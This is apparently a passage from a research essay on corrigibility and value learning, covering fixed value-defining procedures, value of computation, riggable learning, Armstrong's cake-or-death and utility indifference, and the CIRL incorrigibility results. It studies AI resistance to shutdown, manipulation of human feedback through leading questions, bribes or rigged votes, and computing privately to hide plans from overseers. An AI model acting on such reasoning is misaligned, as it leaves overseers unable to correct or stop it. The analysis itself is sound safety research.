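P(V = v | e, h) = P(V = v | e).

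The resident can still tell this AI useful things. She may know that a water main runs under the plot, which affects what would happen if anyone dug there. If a ballot went missing, her protest may be evidence of what was on it. But these are ordinary facts about the world, and once the AI has them, her opinion about the ranking has no further effect.

The argument assumes that the procedure stays the same, doesn't count later remarks among its inputs, and finishes. The last assumption fails for the endless sequence that Skalse and Shovelain describe.

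### Why a remark can be evidence about a calculation

A bounded agent can learn something from other people's opinions about a calculation it has not finished. Most mathematicians believe that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, although nobody has proved it. A student who hears that they believe this has good reason to become more confident that it is true, because years of work on primes have made their hunches better than chance.

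A person's opinion about a value-defining procedure can be evidence in the same way. The procedure in Christiano's definition is one person's very long reflection, and other people know something about how reflection changes a person. In the discussion that followed, Christiano suggested that an AI could "watch or ask us to learn about the behavior of the definition." An objection from someone who has thought about a plan for an afternoon is a small, rough sample of the kind of thinking the procedure would carry on for centuries.

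In standard probability theory, beliefs change only when new evidence arrives. In *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), I. J. Good gave the name "dynamic probability" to a probability that can change through thinking alone. In chess, the rules and the position already settle whether White can force a win, but a player's confidence that White can do so changes as she works through the possible moves. A bounded AI's confidence that its procedure would approve of a plan is also a dynamic probability, so the AI can change it by thinking or by hearing what someone else concluded by thinking.

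How much a person's remark should change the AI's view depends on how often that person is right. In an assistance game, as Rohin Shah pointed out, the designers have to decide how often that is. Here the procedure determines which verdicts are right, so the AI could measure a person's reliability, at least on small questions. Suppose it can run reflections that last an afternoon. It runs 500 of them, asks the person to predict each result, and finds that she gets 400 right. Designers who wanted a more obedient AI might tell it that she is right 99% of the time, but the test would give it reason to believe 80%. Her accuracy on afternoon-long reflections might also be weak evidence of her accuracy on ones that last centuries.

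### A plan that the procedure may not endorse

Suppose an AI is considering a plan that is worth +10 if the AI's procedure would endorse it and −20 if not. The AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the procedure would endorse the plan. A person's verdict on such plans matches the procedure's 80% of the time, whether or not the procedure would endorse them. The AI could also calculate the procedure's verdict itself, which it gets right 99% of the time.

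| What the AI does | Average if the procedure would endorse the plan | Average if it would not | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Follows the person's verdict | 8 | −4 | 4.4 |
| Follows its own calculation | 9.9 | −0.2 | 6.87, before the cost of computing |

Deferring to the person is worth much more than acting at once, even though she is wrong one time in five. But the AI's own calculation is worth even more, close to the 7 it would get if it knew the answer for certain.

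Once the AI has finished the calculation, her verdict no longer affects what it does. Its initial credence of 0.7 that the procedure would endorse the plan is odds of about 2.3 to 1, and the plan is worth carrying out only when the odds are better than 2 to 1. She objects 80% of the time if the procedure would reject the plan and 20% of the time if it would endorse it, so an objection divides the odds by 4. Before the calculation, an objection cuts the odds to 0.58 to 1, and the AI drops the plan. If the calculation comes out in favour of the plan, the odds rise by a factor of 99 to 231 to 1. An objection then lowers them to about 58 to 1, and the AI still goes ahead. If the calculation comes out against the plan, the AI's credence falls to about 0.02, and her approval raises it only to about 0.09, well below the 0.67 needed to go ahead.

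If her objection is 80% reliable, it divides the AI's odds by 4, and the AI stops only if that brings them below 2 to 1. The odds must therefore start below 8 to 1, which is a credence of 8/9, or about 0.89. Her approval leads the AI to act only if its credence is already above 1/3. Outside the range from 1/3 to 8/9, the AI does the same thing whatever she says.

For other numbers, let G be the gain if the procedure would endorse the plan, L the loss if it would not, and r the person's reliability. Her objection stops the AI only while its credence is below

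L·r / (L·r + G·(1 − r)).

The table below gives this limit for a gain of 10 and three sizes of loss.

| Person's reliability | Loss of 1 | Loss of 20 | Loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.968 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.988 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.9995 |

Encouragingly, an objection to a dangerous plan can stop an AI that is nearly sure of itself. The column for a loss of 1 is less encouraging. The AI may see much to gain and little to lose from running the calculation for another week or collecting more data about people. A person who is right 80% of the time could talk such an AI out of a risky plan at a credence of 0.85, but at a credence of 0.3 she could not talk it out of further computing, which would end its need for her opinion about the plan.

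### When people and machines make related mistakes

The example assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. This will often be false, for instance if she formed her view by reading a summary the AI wrote.

Suppose the human is wrong whenever the calculation is wrong. If the calculation favours the plan and she objects, her objection increases the AI's confidence in the calculation. If the calculation were wrong, she would be wrong too and would have approved the plan. She objected, so the calculation must be right.

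Catching every error in the AI's calculation isn't enough to give her influence over a reliable machine, because she must also almost never object without cause. If she catches them all but also objects to about one good plan in five, her objection lowers the odds that a plan is good from 231 to 1 down to about 47 to 1, and the AI goes ahead anyway. Its calculation is so rarely wrong that nearly all her objections are false alarms. She could stop it only if she objected to fewer than about one good plan in 115.

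Several people's objections can stop a plan when one person's cannot. If each person is 80% reliable and their mistakes are independent of each other's and of the machine's, three objections reduce the odds from 231 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1, and a fourth reduces them to 0.9 to 1, which stops the plan. In practice people's mistakes have common causes, so four neighbours who all read the same alarming article provide little more evidence than one.

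A person can also give a reason along with her verdict. Her claim that 8,051 is not prime deserves only as much weight as her record on such questions supports. If she adds that it equals 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying. Similarly, if she identifies the step where the AI's calculation went wrong, the AI can check her objection without trusting her at all. People can correct a bounded agent this way without the agent giving humans any special deference. The reason would work just as well if it came from another machine, or from a stranger who was trying to mislead the AI but happened to be right about that step.

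The 99% figure is also only the AI's estimate of its own reliability. If its calculation were really right 75% of the time, following it would be worth 3.75 on average, less than the 4.4 from following the person. The AI can't learn this from one objection, because it judges the objection in light of its estimate, but it might from a long record of agreements and disagreements. A 99%-reliable calculation and an 80%-reliable person should disagree on about 21 plans in 100. With a 75%-reliable calculation, they would disagree on about 35. But the AI would also see about 35 disagreements if its calculation were 99% reliable and the person were right only 65% of the time. Unless it has tested her separately, it can't tell from the record alone which of them is less reliable than it assumed.

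### The price of thinking

None of this accounts for the resources the calculation uses. In 1991, Stuart Russell, who later developed assistance games, and Eric Wefald worked out how an agent should decide what to think about. Their central quantity is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs a computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. An agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to language models, where the penalty is usually for time or energy.

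The quantity closely resembles the value of information. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) distinguishes the two by whether the information is external, such as a person's answer, or internal, meaning it comes from thinking. A bounded AI can compare them directly. In the example, asking is better than acting at once by 3.4, and calculating is better by 5.87. If the AI could do only one, it would calculate unless that cost at least 2.47 more than asking.

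The AI can also do both, and then an objection may have an effect between stopping the AI and doing nothing. Suppose asking costs nothing. If the person objects, the AI's credence falls to 0.37, and dropping the plan is worth 0. Calculating at that point is worth 3.52 before its cost. If she approves, the credence rises to 0.90, and calculating improves on going ahead by only 1.83. The AI's best course therefore depends on the cost of the calculation:

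- Above 3.52, it asks her and does what she says.
- Between 1.83 and 3.52, it goes ahead if she approves. If she objects, it does the calculation and follows the result, which overrules her in about 37% of cases.
- Below 1.83, it calculates without asking her.

In the middle range, people might easily mistake the AI's behaviour for obedience. It always pauses when someone objects, but it uses the pause to check that person's verdict, and more than a third of the time it resumes.

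Computing tends to get cheaper. If the calculation costs 64 today and the price halves every two years, the AI will still follow her verdict eight years from now, when the price is 4. After ten years it will treat her objections as a reason to check, and after twelve it will stop asking. The change can also come sooner, because one calculation may cover many plans. An AI that expects a thousand plans like this one could gain up to 2,470 by working out the procedure's verdicts on all of them at once, so it would pay any price below that. It would also have a reason to obtain more computers.

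In the model that *Learning to select computations* describes, a computation uses up resources but has no other effects outside the agent. Asking a person a question also reveals what the AI is planning, and she may then delay the AI, tell others, or decide to shut it down. An AI that considers these outcomes bad by its own values will count them against asking, which gives it a further reason to think privately.

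*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* reports that finding the exact best sequence of computations is intractable. It also reports that a good reasoner would probably do better with no such planning than with perfect planning, because it would reach the same decisions with less computing. Some planning can still be better than either extreme, so researchers often use a rule that considers only the immediate benefit of the next computation.

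A rule like this can lead an AI to consult too few people. Suppose its credence is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. One objection would lower the odds to 4.75 to 1, which wouldn't stop it, so an AI that looks only one question ahead would ask no one. But two independent objections would lower the odds to about 1.2 to 1 and stop it. Asking two people and dropping the plan if both object is worth 8.76 on average, compared with 8.5 for going straight ahead.

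*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises a more general difficulty. An agent that reasons about how much computation its reasoning should use needs computation for that too, and working out how to limit this extra computation takes still more. At some point it has to follow a rule that it hasn't evaluated. Designers could choose this rule, and they might choose "ask a person when in doubt". People's influence would then come from the rule, and it would last only as long as the AI couldn't find out with little computation that another rule served its values better.

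### The same arithmetic for facts about people

The numbers in the example would be the same if the unknown were a fact about a person. Rob might be unsure whether Alice would love a plan, and a 99%-reliable record of what she likes could replace the AI's own calculation. With the same stakes, her 80%-reliable objection would stop him only if he was less than 8/9 sure that she would love it. The result doesn't depend on whether the uncertainty is empirical or logical. Neth's objections to the off-switch game also apply in both cases.

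The two cases differ in who can supply the answer and what it takes to get it. In the envelope story from Astral Codex Ten, the AI can't learn what is written on the paper by thinking, beyond what it can infer from things it already knows. It must get the information from the owner, or from something her knowledge has affected, such as her behaviour or a record of her brain. Until then, it depends on people, who have some control over when it learns the answer because they can decide what to tell it and what to let it observe.

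When nobody has run the procedure, a person's verdict is only her estimate of its output, and the AI can make its own estimates. It can improve them on computers it already has, without anyone's cooperation and without its makers noticing. Its makers can limit how much computing it gets, but may find it hard to stop it from using the same computers more efficiently.

The two cases also differ in how reliable the person can be. In the empirical case, Alice can sometimes be almost perfectly reliable, since she knows how she feels about hotels. At 99% reliability, her objection would stop Rob until he was 99.5% sure. It's hard to see how anyone could predict the result of a centuries-long reflection that reliably, unless the question were so easy that the AI could answer it too.

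In one respect, though, an AI with a fixed procedure has less reason to resist being stopped, because the procedure gives the same output whoever computes it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's argument pointed out that people who shut down an AI would almost certainly pursue their values with later AIs, quite possibly including an improved version of the one they had stopped. If a later AI finished the same calculation and acted on it, the only loss by the first AI's values would be the delay.

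Whether the AI accepts shutdown depends on what people would do afterwards. Suppose the AI thinks they would keep the procedure with probability k, and otherwise replace it with something worth 0 by the present procedure's standard. If the delay loses 0.5, being shut down is worth 6.87k − 0.5. If the AI's own calculation loses 1, staying on is worth 5.87. The AI then accepts shutdown only if k is above about 0.93. People who press the button because they have come to doubt the procedure will probably want to change it, so the AI would have the strongest reason to resist them then.

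### Reflections too long to compute

A defender of indirect normativity might answer that the calculation will always take a lot of computation. Simulating centuries of thought could be beyond any machine. If the AI can never closely estimate the output, it will always be unsure of its values, and people's opinions will always be of some use to it.

In the example, however, a fairly crude estimate of the output is enough. Suppose the best estimate the AI can compute is right 78% of the time, slightly less often than the person. If the estimate comes out in favour of the plan, the AI's credence rises from 0.7 to just above 8/9, and her objection no longer stops it. Once the estimate is right about 83% of the time, her approval also stops mattering when the estimate comes out against the plan. The AI can overrule someone who is right more often than its estimate because it already leaned towards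 the plan before making the estimate.

For people to remain useful, the calculation must be out of the AI's reach, and its estimates that take little compute must be clearly worse than people's judgment, even though people can't carry out the calculation either. People's judgment will probably also get worse as the reflection gets longer. A person may predict fairly well what she would think after another week, but much less well what she would think after five hundred years. If her reliability falls to 55%, her objection stops the AI only while its credence is below about 0.71, and asking her improves on acting at once by just 0.15.

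Some questions have answers that nobody can estimate. The AI stays uncertain about these forever, but a human remark gives it no information, so it acts on the average of the possibilities, as Cohen described. People keep their influence only over questions they can judge better than both chance and the AI.

A better argument that such questions exist is that a person's brain already does something close to the first hours of the reflection in the definition. To find out what an hour of careful human thought would conclude, an AI could simulate a person or ask one, and for a long time asking may take far fewer resources. This is a good reason for an AI to keep consulting people, perhaps many of them, and to give them time to think.

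An operator's objection is a weaker reason for the AI to obey when the AI already holds the procedure. The AI is trying to predict the procedure's output as well as it can, and its operators may not be the best predictors. It might learn more from a philosopher on another continent, or from a panel of strangers who discuss the question for a month. It would also choose what to ask and when. If an operator shouts "stop" in the middle of a project, over a question the AI thinks it has already answered, the AI gets evidence it did not want and gives it no more weight than anyone else's.

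The counter-argument is strongest for weak systems. If an AI's own estimates are right only 60% of the time, an estimate that favours the plan raises the odds in its favour to 3.5 to 1. An objection from a person who is 80% reliable then lowers them to 0.9 to 1, so she can stop the plan. An AI only just intelligent enough to pursue a goal of this kind might defer for years, but it might also be weak enough for people to switch off without its agreement.

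## Procedures that depend on what living people do

An AI whose values are defined by a fixed procedure can stop needing human opinions, because everything that determines the procedure's answer already exists. Designers could try to prevent this by making part of the answer depend on what people say or choose later. A person's objection would then help to determine the AI's values, whereas under a fixed procedure it is only evidence about them. Similarly, a passenger who says the train leaves at nine gives evidence about the timetable that better evidence can outweigh, while the manager who sets the timetable makes nine the departure time by saying so.

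In the town with the empty plot, the council could tell the AI to build whatever the residents vote for next spring. The AI may predict the vote well, but if its prediction is wrong, its instruction is still to build what the residents chose.

Skalse and Shovelain arrived at this kind of design because the process that defines their AI's values fails if the answer depends on a fact that nobody has discovered yet. They considered letting the process call for new information, such as survey results. But the AI could probably influence the survey, and the results would also depend on the day it was held. They were unsure how to guarantee that such a process still defines anything, and thought it would be very difficult to give the AI the right incentives.

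In the notation used so far, V = f(e) becomes

V = f(e(a)),

where a is what the AI does. The AI can now get a high score in two ways. It can do well by the standard V, or it can choose a so that V turns out to be a standard that is easy to meet.

### Cake or death

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Stuart Armstrong worked through this problem with an example borrowed from the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce and 0 otherwise. The agent can also ask a person first and will adopt whatever she answers.

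A naive agent judges all its future actions by its present values, which here give equal weight to baking cakes and causing deaths. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. By its present values, those outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which is worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

Armstrong's first correction is to judge each outcome by the values the agent would hold in that outcome. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks. But if it has already worked out that she will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, because it will bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question and causes three deaths. Knowing what she would say doesn't change its values, because they change only when she speaks. If it could make three cakes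 but only one death, it would sacrifice something to get her to say "cake".

An agent has many ways to get the answer it wants. Armstrong mentions choosing whom to ask, waiting until that person is tired, asking leading questions, offering bribes, making threats, and taking over the channel through which the answers arrive.

Agents that only learn facts don't have this problem, because a reasoner who updates correctly can't predict which way its own beliefs will move. Armstrong proposed holding values to the same standard, which he called conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate utility function u and every action a,

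E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct) now.

An agent that meets this condition and knows she will say "cake" already values cake.

Armstrong then found a case that this condition doesn't rule out. An agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. If it stays undecided about which thing is right, it will make three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. If a reliable source told it that the right thing is whichever is harder to make, it would make only one item, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Its probability that cake is right is one half whether it listens or not, so it satisfies the condition even though it avoids learning which thing is right. Armstrong strengthened the condition so that it must also hold given any further fact, which rules out this case. He said it wasn't clear how to build such an agent, or whether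 the stronger condition was too strict to be useful.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes, in general terms, agents that learn their goal while they pursue it. The agent's actions and observations form a history h. For each complete history, a learning process assigns each reward function R a probability of being the correct one. The agent's policy π determines what it does in every situation.

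A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy can't change the reward function it will end up with on average:

Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R is the same for every π.

This must hold at every point in the agent's life, as well as at the start. A process that breaks this rule is riggable.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires that each possible environment μ already settles how likely each reward function is, and that the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

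P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Being a banker is easier, so the child gets 10 if its goal is banking and 1 if its goal is medicine. Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | The process is |
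|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the first row, the correct career is already a fact, and either parent can report it. In the second row, there may be no such fact. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is correct, while a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. If a fact about the environment settled the matter, both careers would have to be correct, which is impossible. The child's choice of which parent to ask therefore settles it.

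In the third row, the child picks its career by picking which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues then subtract 1 from the reward for asking the mother, whichever career is correct. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet by either reward function, it would have done better to ask the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to make one.

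An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two goals without changing which side it plays. Either way, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the goals because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, an AI could force a person to answer a question at random. If the odds match the AI's original expectations, the average doesn't change, but her answer is no longer evidence of what she wants.

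Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, given a rich enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. But the equivalent process can be very strange. For the second row of the table, it involves environments in which the correct goal is one and a half times banking minus half of medicine, a goal no parent recommended.

### Whether assistance games have this problem

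*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that the robot in an assistance game would also try to manipulate what it learns. If the robot assumes people are perfectly rational, and can predict and influence them, it could force a person to confirm whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

Paul Christiano disagreed. In an assistance game, the person's preferences exist before the robot's first action, and her words are a consequence of them. A robot that understands this can't expect to change her preferences by changing her words. It won't treat her words as evidence if it can see that it caused them, and if it can't see that, it has no reason to try to influence what she says. Christiano wrote that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong feared.

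Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the discussion, illustrated this with an AI deciding whether to give someone heroin. The AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin, in which case a dose is worth 5 to them, and otherwise it is worth −5. It assumes the person will report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had a dose. Giving the dose is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 on average, and the AI would learn just as much without giving it, so it withholds the dose.

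Taylor then described a design that would misbehave. It has two models of the person, one to predict what they will say and one to interpret it. The first correctly predicts that anyone who gets heroin will say they like it. The second still treats such statements as right 80% of the time, so it would raise the chance that the person likes heroin from 40% to about 73%. That makes the dose worth about 2.3, so the AI gives it. Taylor added that nobody, as far as she knew, had advocated such a design. Armstrong replied that it wasn't quite what he meant either. His AI would assume that people always choose rationally, and would explain the request by concluding that this person likes heroin whenever someone forces it on them.

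Christiano and Taylor are right about a robot with one consistent model in which people's preferences give rise to their words. But Armstrong's concern remains if nobody can write that model. He said he hadn't seen a decent proposal for one, and Christiano also doubted that it was possible. Designers who can't say how preferences give rise to words might tell the AI that the right goal is whatever people say it is. A commenter on *Learning values versus indifference* compared this with an AI that learns about morality from a button people press. If the AI thinks that pressing the button makes something moral, it will press the button itself. It won't if it thinks that morality is only one of several possible causes of a press.

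The cruder definition is also the natural one for an AI at an early stage. A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts, *Proper value learning through indifference*, pointed out that it is much easier to tell a young AI to follow the contents of an input field its programmers control than to follow a fact that neither it nor they can affect. The programmers will want to correct mistakes they can't yet describe, so the corrections have to come later, when the AI can already influence those corrections.

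There is another reason to leave something for people to decide. Armstrong argued that even a robot that learned everything about human behaviour would still have to settle questions that people haven't, such as how to weigh what they say they want against what they do, or how to value the existence of future people. Christiano's impression was that Stuart Russell would have the AI learn how people want to reason about such questions, and then do the reasoning itself. The AI could then, once again, finish the calculation without people.

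### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a repair that works for any learning process, which they explain with three instructions about an envelope:

- Maximise whatever reward someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what someone wrote in the past, so this is uninfluenceable.
- Maximise whatever reward this envelope contains an hour from now. This is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself.
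- Maximise whatever reward this envelope would have contained an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. This is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

The general version uses a default policy π₀, such as doing nothing. For each environment, the correct reward function is the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed π₀:

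P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h).

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) does the same for a single event, such as a person saying yes. It replaces that event, which the agent might bring about, with the event that the person would have said yes if the agent had always followed the default policy.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid. The agent starts one step from the father, two from the mother, one from some money and one from a stethoscope. Each step subtracts 0.1 from its reward. It gets 10 for reaching the money if banking is the correct career, and 1 for reaching the stethoscope if medicine is. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and stays evenly split between the careers if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so it treats the correct career as whichever one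 she would name. The table scores both agents by her answer.

| What the agent believes | Standard agent | Its own estimate | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
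| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

The standard agent makes a different mistake in each row. In the first, it takes four extra steps to get an answer it already knows, because the answer counts only once someone has given it. In the second, it avoids asking a question whose answer would be unfavorable. In the third, it asks the wrong person because he is closer.

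The counterfactual agent corrects all three mistakes, but in the first two rows it does so without asking anyone. It already knows what the mother would say, and under its definition her actually saying it adds nothing. It asks her only when it can't predict her answer. Her answer is again evidence, so the agent will consult her less as its model of her improves.

The same happens with a more cooperative default, such as showing each plan to an operator and waiting for approval. The AI's values would then depend on how she would have reacted to the plan. An AI that was sure she would have approved could go ahead without showing her the plan. Working out how she would have reacted may take facts about her, a long simulation, or both, but it doesn't require her to decide anything.

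A counterfactual definition can make an actual objection count for less. Under the instruction about the AI that was never switched on, the relevant people are those of a world without the AI. Real people have lived with it, read what it wrote and perhaps come to depend on it. The AI has to adjust for these influences before it can treat what real people say as evidence of what people in the other world would have said, and this gets harder the longer the AI runs. The people in the other world also never saw the AI's plans, so they would never have said "stop" to any of them.

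Defining the right conditions directly is no easier. In the discussion of *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong suggested counting something as bad if people would have said so "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated", and noted that those words would need definitions too. Another commenter answered that designers need only describe one pressure-free environment. A default policy does roughly this, but the environment it describes never came about. Armstrong and colleagues add that designers would still have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent".

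### A vote worth rigging

The residents' vote next spring shows what a lasting human role costs. Suppose they will choose between a car park and a garden. The AI would score 10 for building a car park that they had voted for and 4 for a garden that they had voted for. Building the wrong one is worth 0. Let p be the AI's probability that the car park wins. If the AI waits for the vote, it expects

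10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p.

At p = 0.5 this is 7. If the AI built now, its best choice would be the car park, worth 5 on average. The vote is therefore worth 2 to the AI, so it has a reason to make sure the vote takes place and to protect the ballot boxes. But its expected score also rises with p, which gives it a reason to fix the result. If it could raise p to 0.9 with a persuasive campaign, it would expect 9.4, so it would give up as much as 2.4 to do so.

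*Learning values versus indifference* presents this as a general feature of AIs that are uncertain about their values and learn them by asking people. Such an AI wants to learn and to preserve the process by which it learns, but it also wants to push the result towards whichever goal it can satisfy best. It could campaign without lying, for example by mentioning the garden's upkeep to residents more often than the car park's fumes.

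If the AI's goal were to build what the residents wanted on the day it started work, it would gain nothing by campaigning, because it couldn't change what they had wanted then. But it could also work out what they wanted from old ballots and conversations, so the vote would be unnecessary.

The incentive to steer the vote comes from the difference between the scores of 10 and 4. If the AI expected to score 7 for either project, it would expect 7 at every value of p. The vote would still be worth 3.5 to it at p = 0.5, but it would have no reason to campaign. People can therefore safely have the last word on questions where the AI can satisfy every possible answer equally well, such as the colour of a bench. Armstrong considered adding a compensating reward to create this balance on all questions, but said the approach seemed to have many problems and he could not get it to work. One difficulty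 is that the scores would have to stay equal as circumstances changed. An AI that had already stocked up on concrete could build a better car park, so it would again care who won.

*Optimisation in manipulating humans* suggests a test for manipulation of this kind. Under this test, a learning process is honest if the values people end up with don't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values. In the town, the test would compare the vote with the one that would have followed if the AI had been better at building gardens. The test is useful, but it doesn't remove the AI's motive to manipulate.

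### Indifference to the direction of learning

Armstrong's best-known attempt to remove the motive began as an idea for shutdown. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaved. A clever AI would try to control the detonator or the person, so he looked for a way to make it not care. Armstrong later extended the idea to changes of goal.

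He explains the principle with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Someone who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam could offer to give £9 to the malaria charity in return. By the donor's own standard, £10 to Oxfam does as much good as £1 to the malaria charity, so with the £9 added, switching does exactly as much good as before.

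For an AI, the designers can make the payment in utility. When its goal changes from u to v, its overall utility becomes

U = v − E[v | the goal changes to v] + E[u | the goal stays u] + C,

where C collects the payments from earlier changes. Suppose the AI expects to score 10 if it keeps u. If its programmers give it a goal on which it expects to score 4, its total is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10. If they give it one on which it expects to score 100, its total is 100 − 100 + 10 = 10. It therefore has no reason to prefer either goal, or to influence which one they choose. The term for keeping u refers to something that almost never happens. Armstrong suggests sending the programmers' signal through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the AI can calculate what it would have scored in that case.

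This removes the AI's incentive to steer people, but also its incentive to pay attention to them. An indifferent AI won't seek out the programmers' views, and Armstrong accepts that it might take apart the machinery for changing its goals if it needed the raw materials. One commenter said the proposal "just makes the AI hold still while values are force-fed to it".

The AI also ignores changes to its goal that it knows are coming. Suppose its present goal is to increase farm output, and it knows that its programmers will tell it tomorrow to protect a wetland. Draining the wetland today would add 1 to farm output and destroy something worth 100 under tomorrow's goal. The compensation tomorrow cancels the loss of 100, so the AI drains the wetland. Armstrong calls this willingness to sacrifice the future "a feature of the setup, not a bug", although he grants that it may be undesirable. When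 a reader pointed out that an ideal moral learner would already be acting on what it expected to be told, he answered that he couldn't guarantee that, only the weaker result that the agent doesn't care about the changes.

Other commenters worried about saboteurs, and about programmers who were corrupt or made mistakes. Armstrong answered that the AI would resist any change of goal that didn't come through the approved process. This protection is only as good as the designers' definition of that process, and the AI would accept a terrible goal from the approved programmers as readily as a good one. He also suggested adding a separate, adjustable preference for learning. This would upset the balance, but he thought the designers could estimate by how much.

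In *Learning desiderata*, Armstrong says that an AI that learns its values should want to learn, should not bias what it learns, and should not harm the world by learning. He judged that ordinary value learning achieves only the first of these and indifference at most the third. He thought that another of his ideas, factoring out, arguably achieves all three, although problems with its counterfactuals might undo the third. He also describes a possible ideal, a boxed oracle (an AI confined to answering questions) that tries to learn what values people would have had in a world where it didn't exist. The oracle avoids bias by using a counterfactual, so it too could do without living people once it could predict them well enough.

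A commenter described another approach, which he attributed to the researcher Tom Everitt. The designers fix the AI's initial beliefs about values and forbid any action that would make people's signals a biased guide to those values. The values again exist before the AI acts, and the AI can still come to need fewer signals as it learns, even though it may not bias them.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". To avoid this, designers would have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance, which is hard if they want to allow corrections because they expect to have overlooked something. The researchers suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

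The protection that "almost" gives would depend on the AI as well as the process. In the town, each percentage point of p is worth 0.06 to the AI. If the AI loses 0.5 by campaigning, it will leave the residents alone unless it can shift p by more than about eight points. With the same goal and instructions, a poor persuader would stay out of the vote and a sufficiently good one would campaign.

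## When the definition of the values is itself mistaken

Suppose the AI in the town announces it will build a car park on the empty plot, and two people object. One says its search has missed a better ordering of the forty uses. That objection is about what the ranking rule recommends, so the AI has a reason to check it. The other says the council gave it the wrong rule. That objection gives the AI no reason to stop, because it uses the rule to judge every outcome, including the one in which the council replaces the rule.

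In the notation V = f(e), telling the AI "you have misjudged V" corrects its estimate of f(e), while telling it "we defined V wrongly" corrects f. An AI that is unsure of e, or has not finished computing f(e), can learn from the first correction. It cannot represent the second, because its probabilities allow for doubt about people and about its own arithmetic but assume that f is correct.

### The drugging example

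Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an AI whose designers tell it to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. The designers expect that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The AI does not know what satisfies people, so it has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. When the designers try to turn it off to stop it from drugging people, it resists.

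The designers' complaint has no effect on the AI's goal. Suppose people's satisfaction averages 6 out of 10 without drugs, 8 on stimulants and 9 on opiates. Turning the AI off would bring the average back to 6. The AI treats the designers' horror as evidence that a handful of people currently score about 2, which by its formula is a reason to drug them as well. It can use better evidence to choose the drug and the dose, but no evidence can lead it to conclude that satisfaction was the wrong thing to measure.

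### A sign error

The mistake can be much smaller than that. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies small assistance games, technically called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the designers may have made one programming error.

In one game, a robot chooses between a safe task worth 1 to a human and a risky task worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky task is worth either 2 or −50. The human recommends a task, and the robot decides whether to follow the advice. The robot has the right formula in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, it has 2 + 52θ because of a sign error it doesn't know about.

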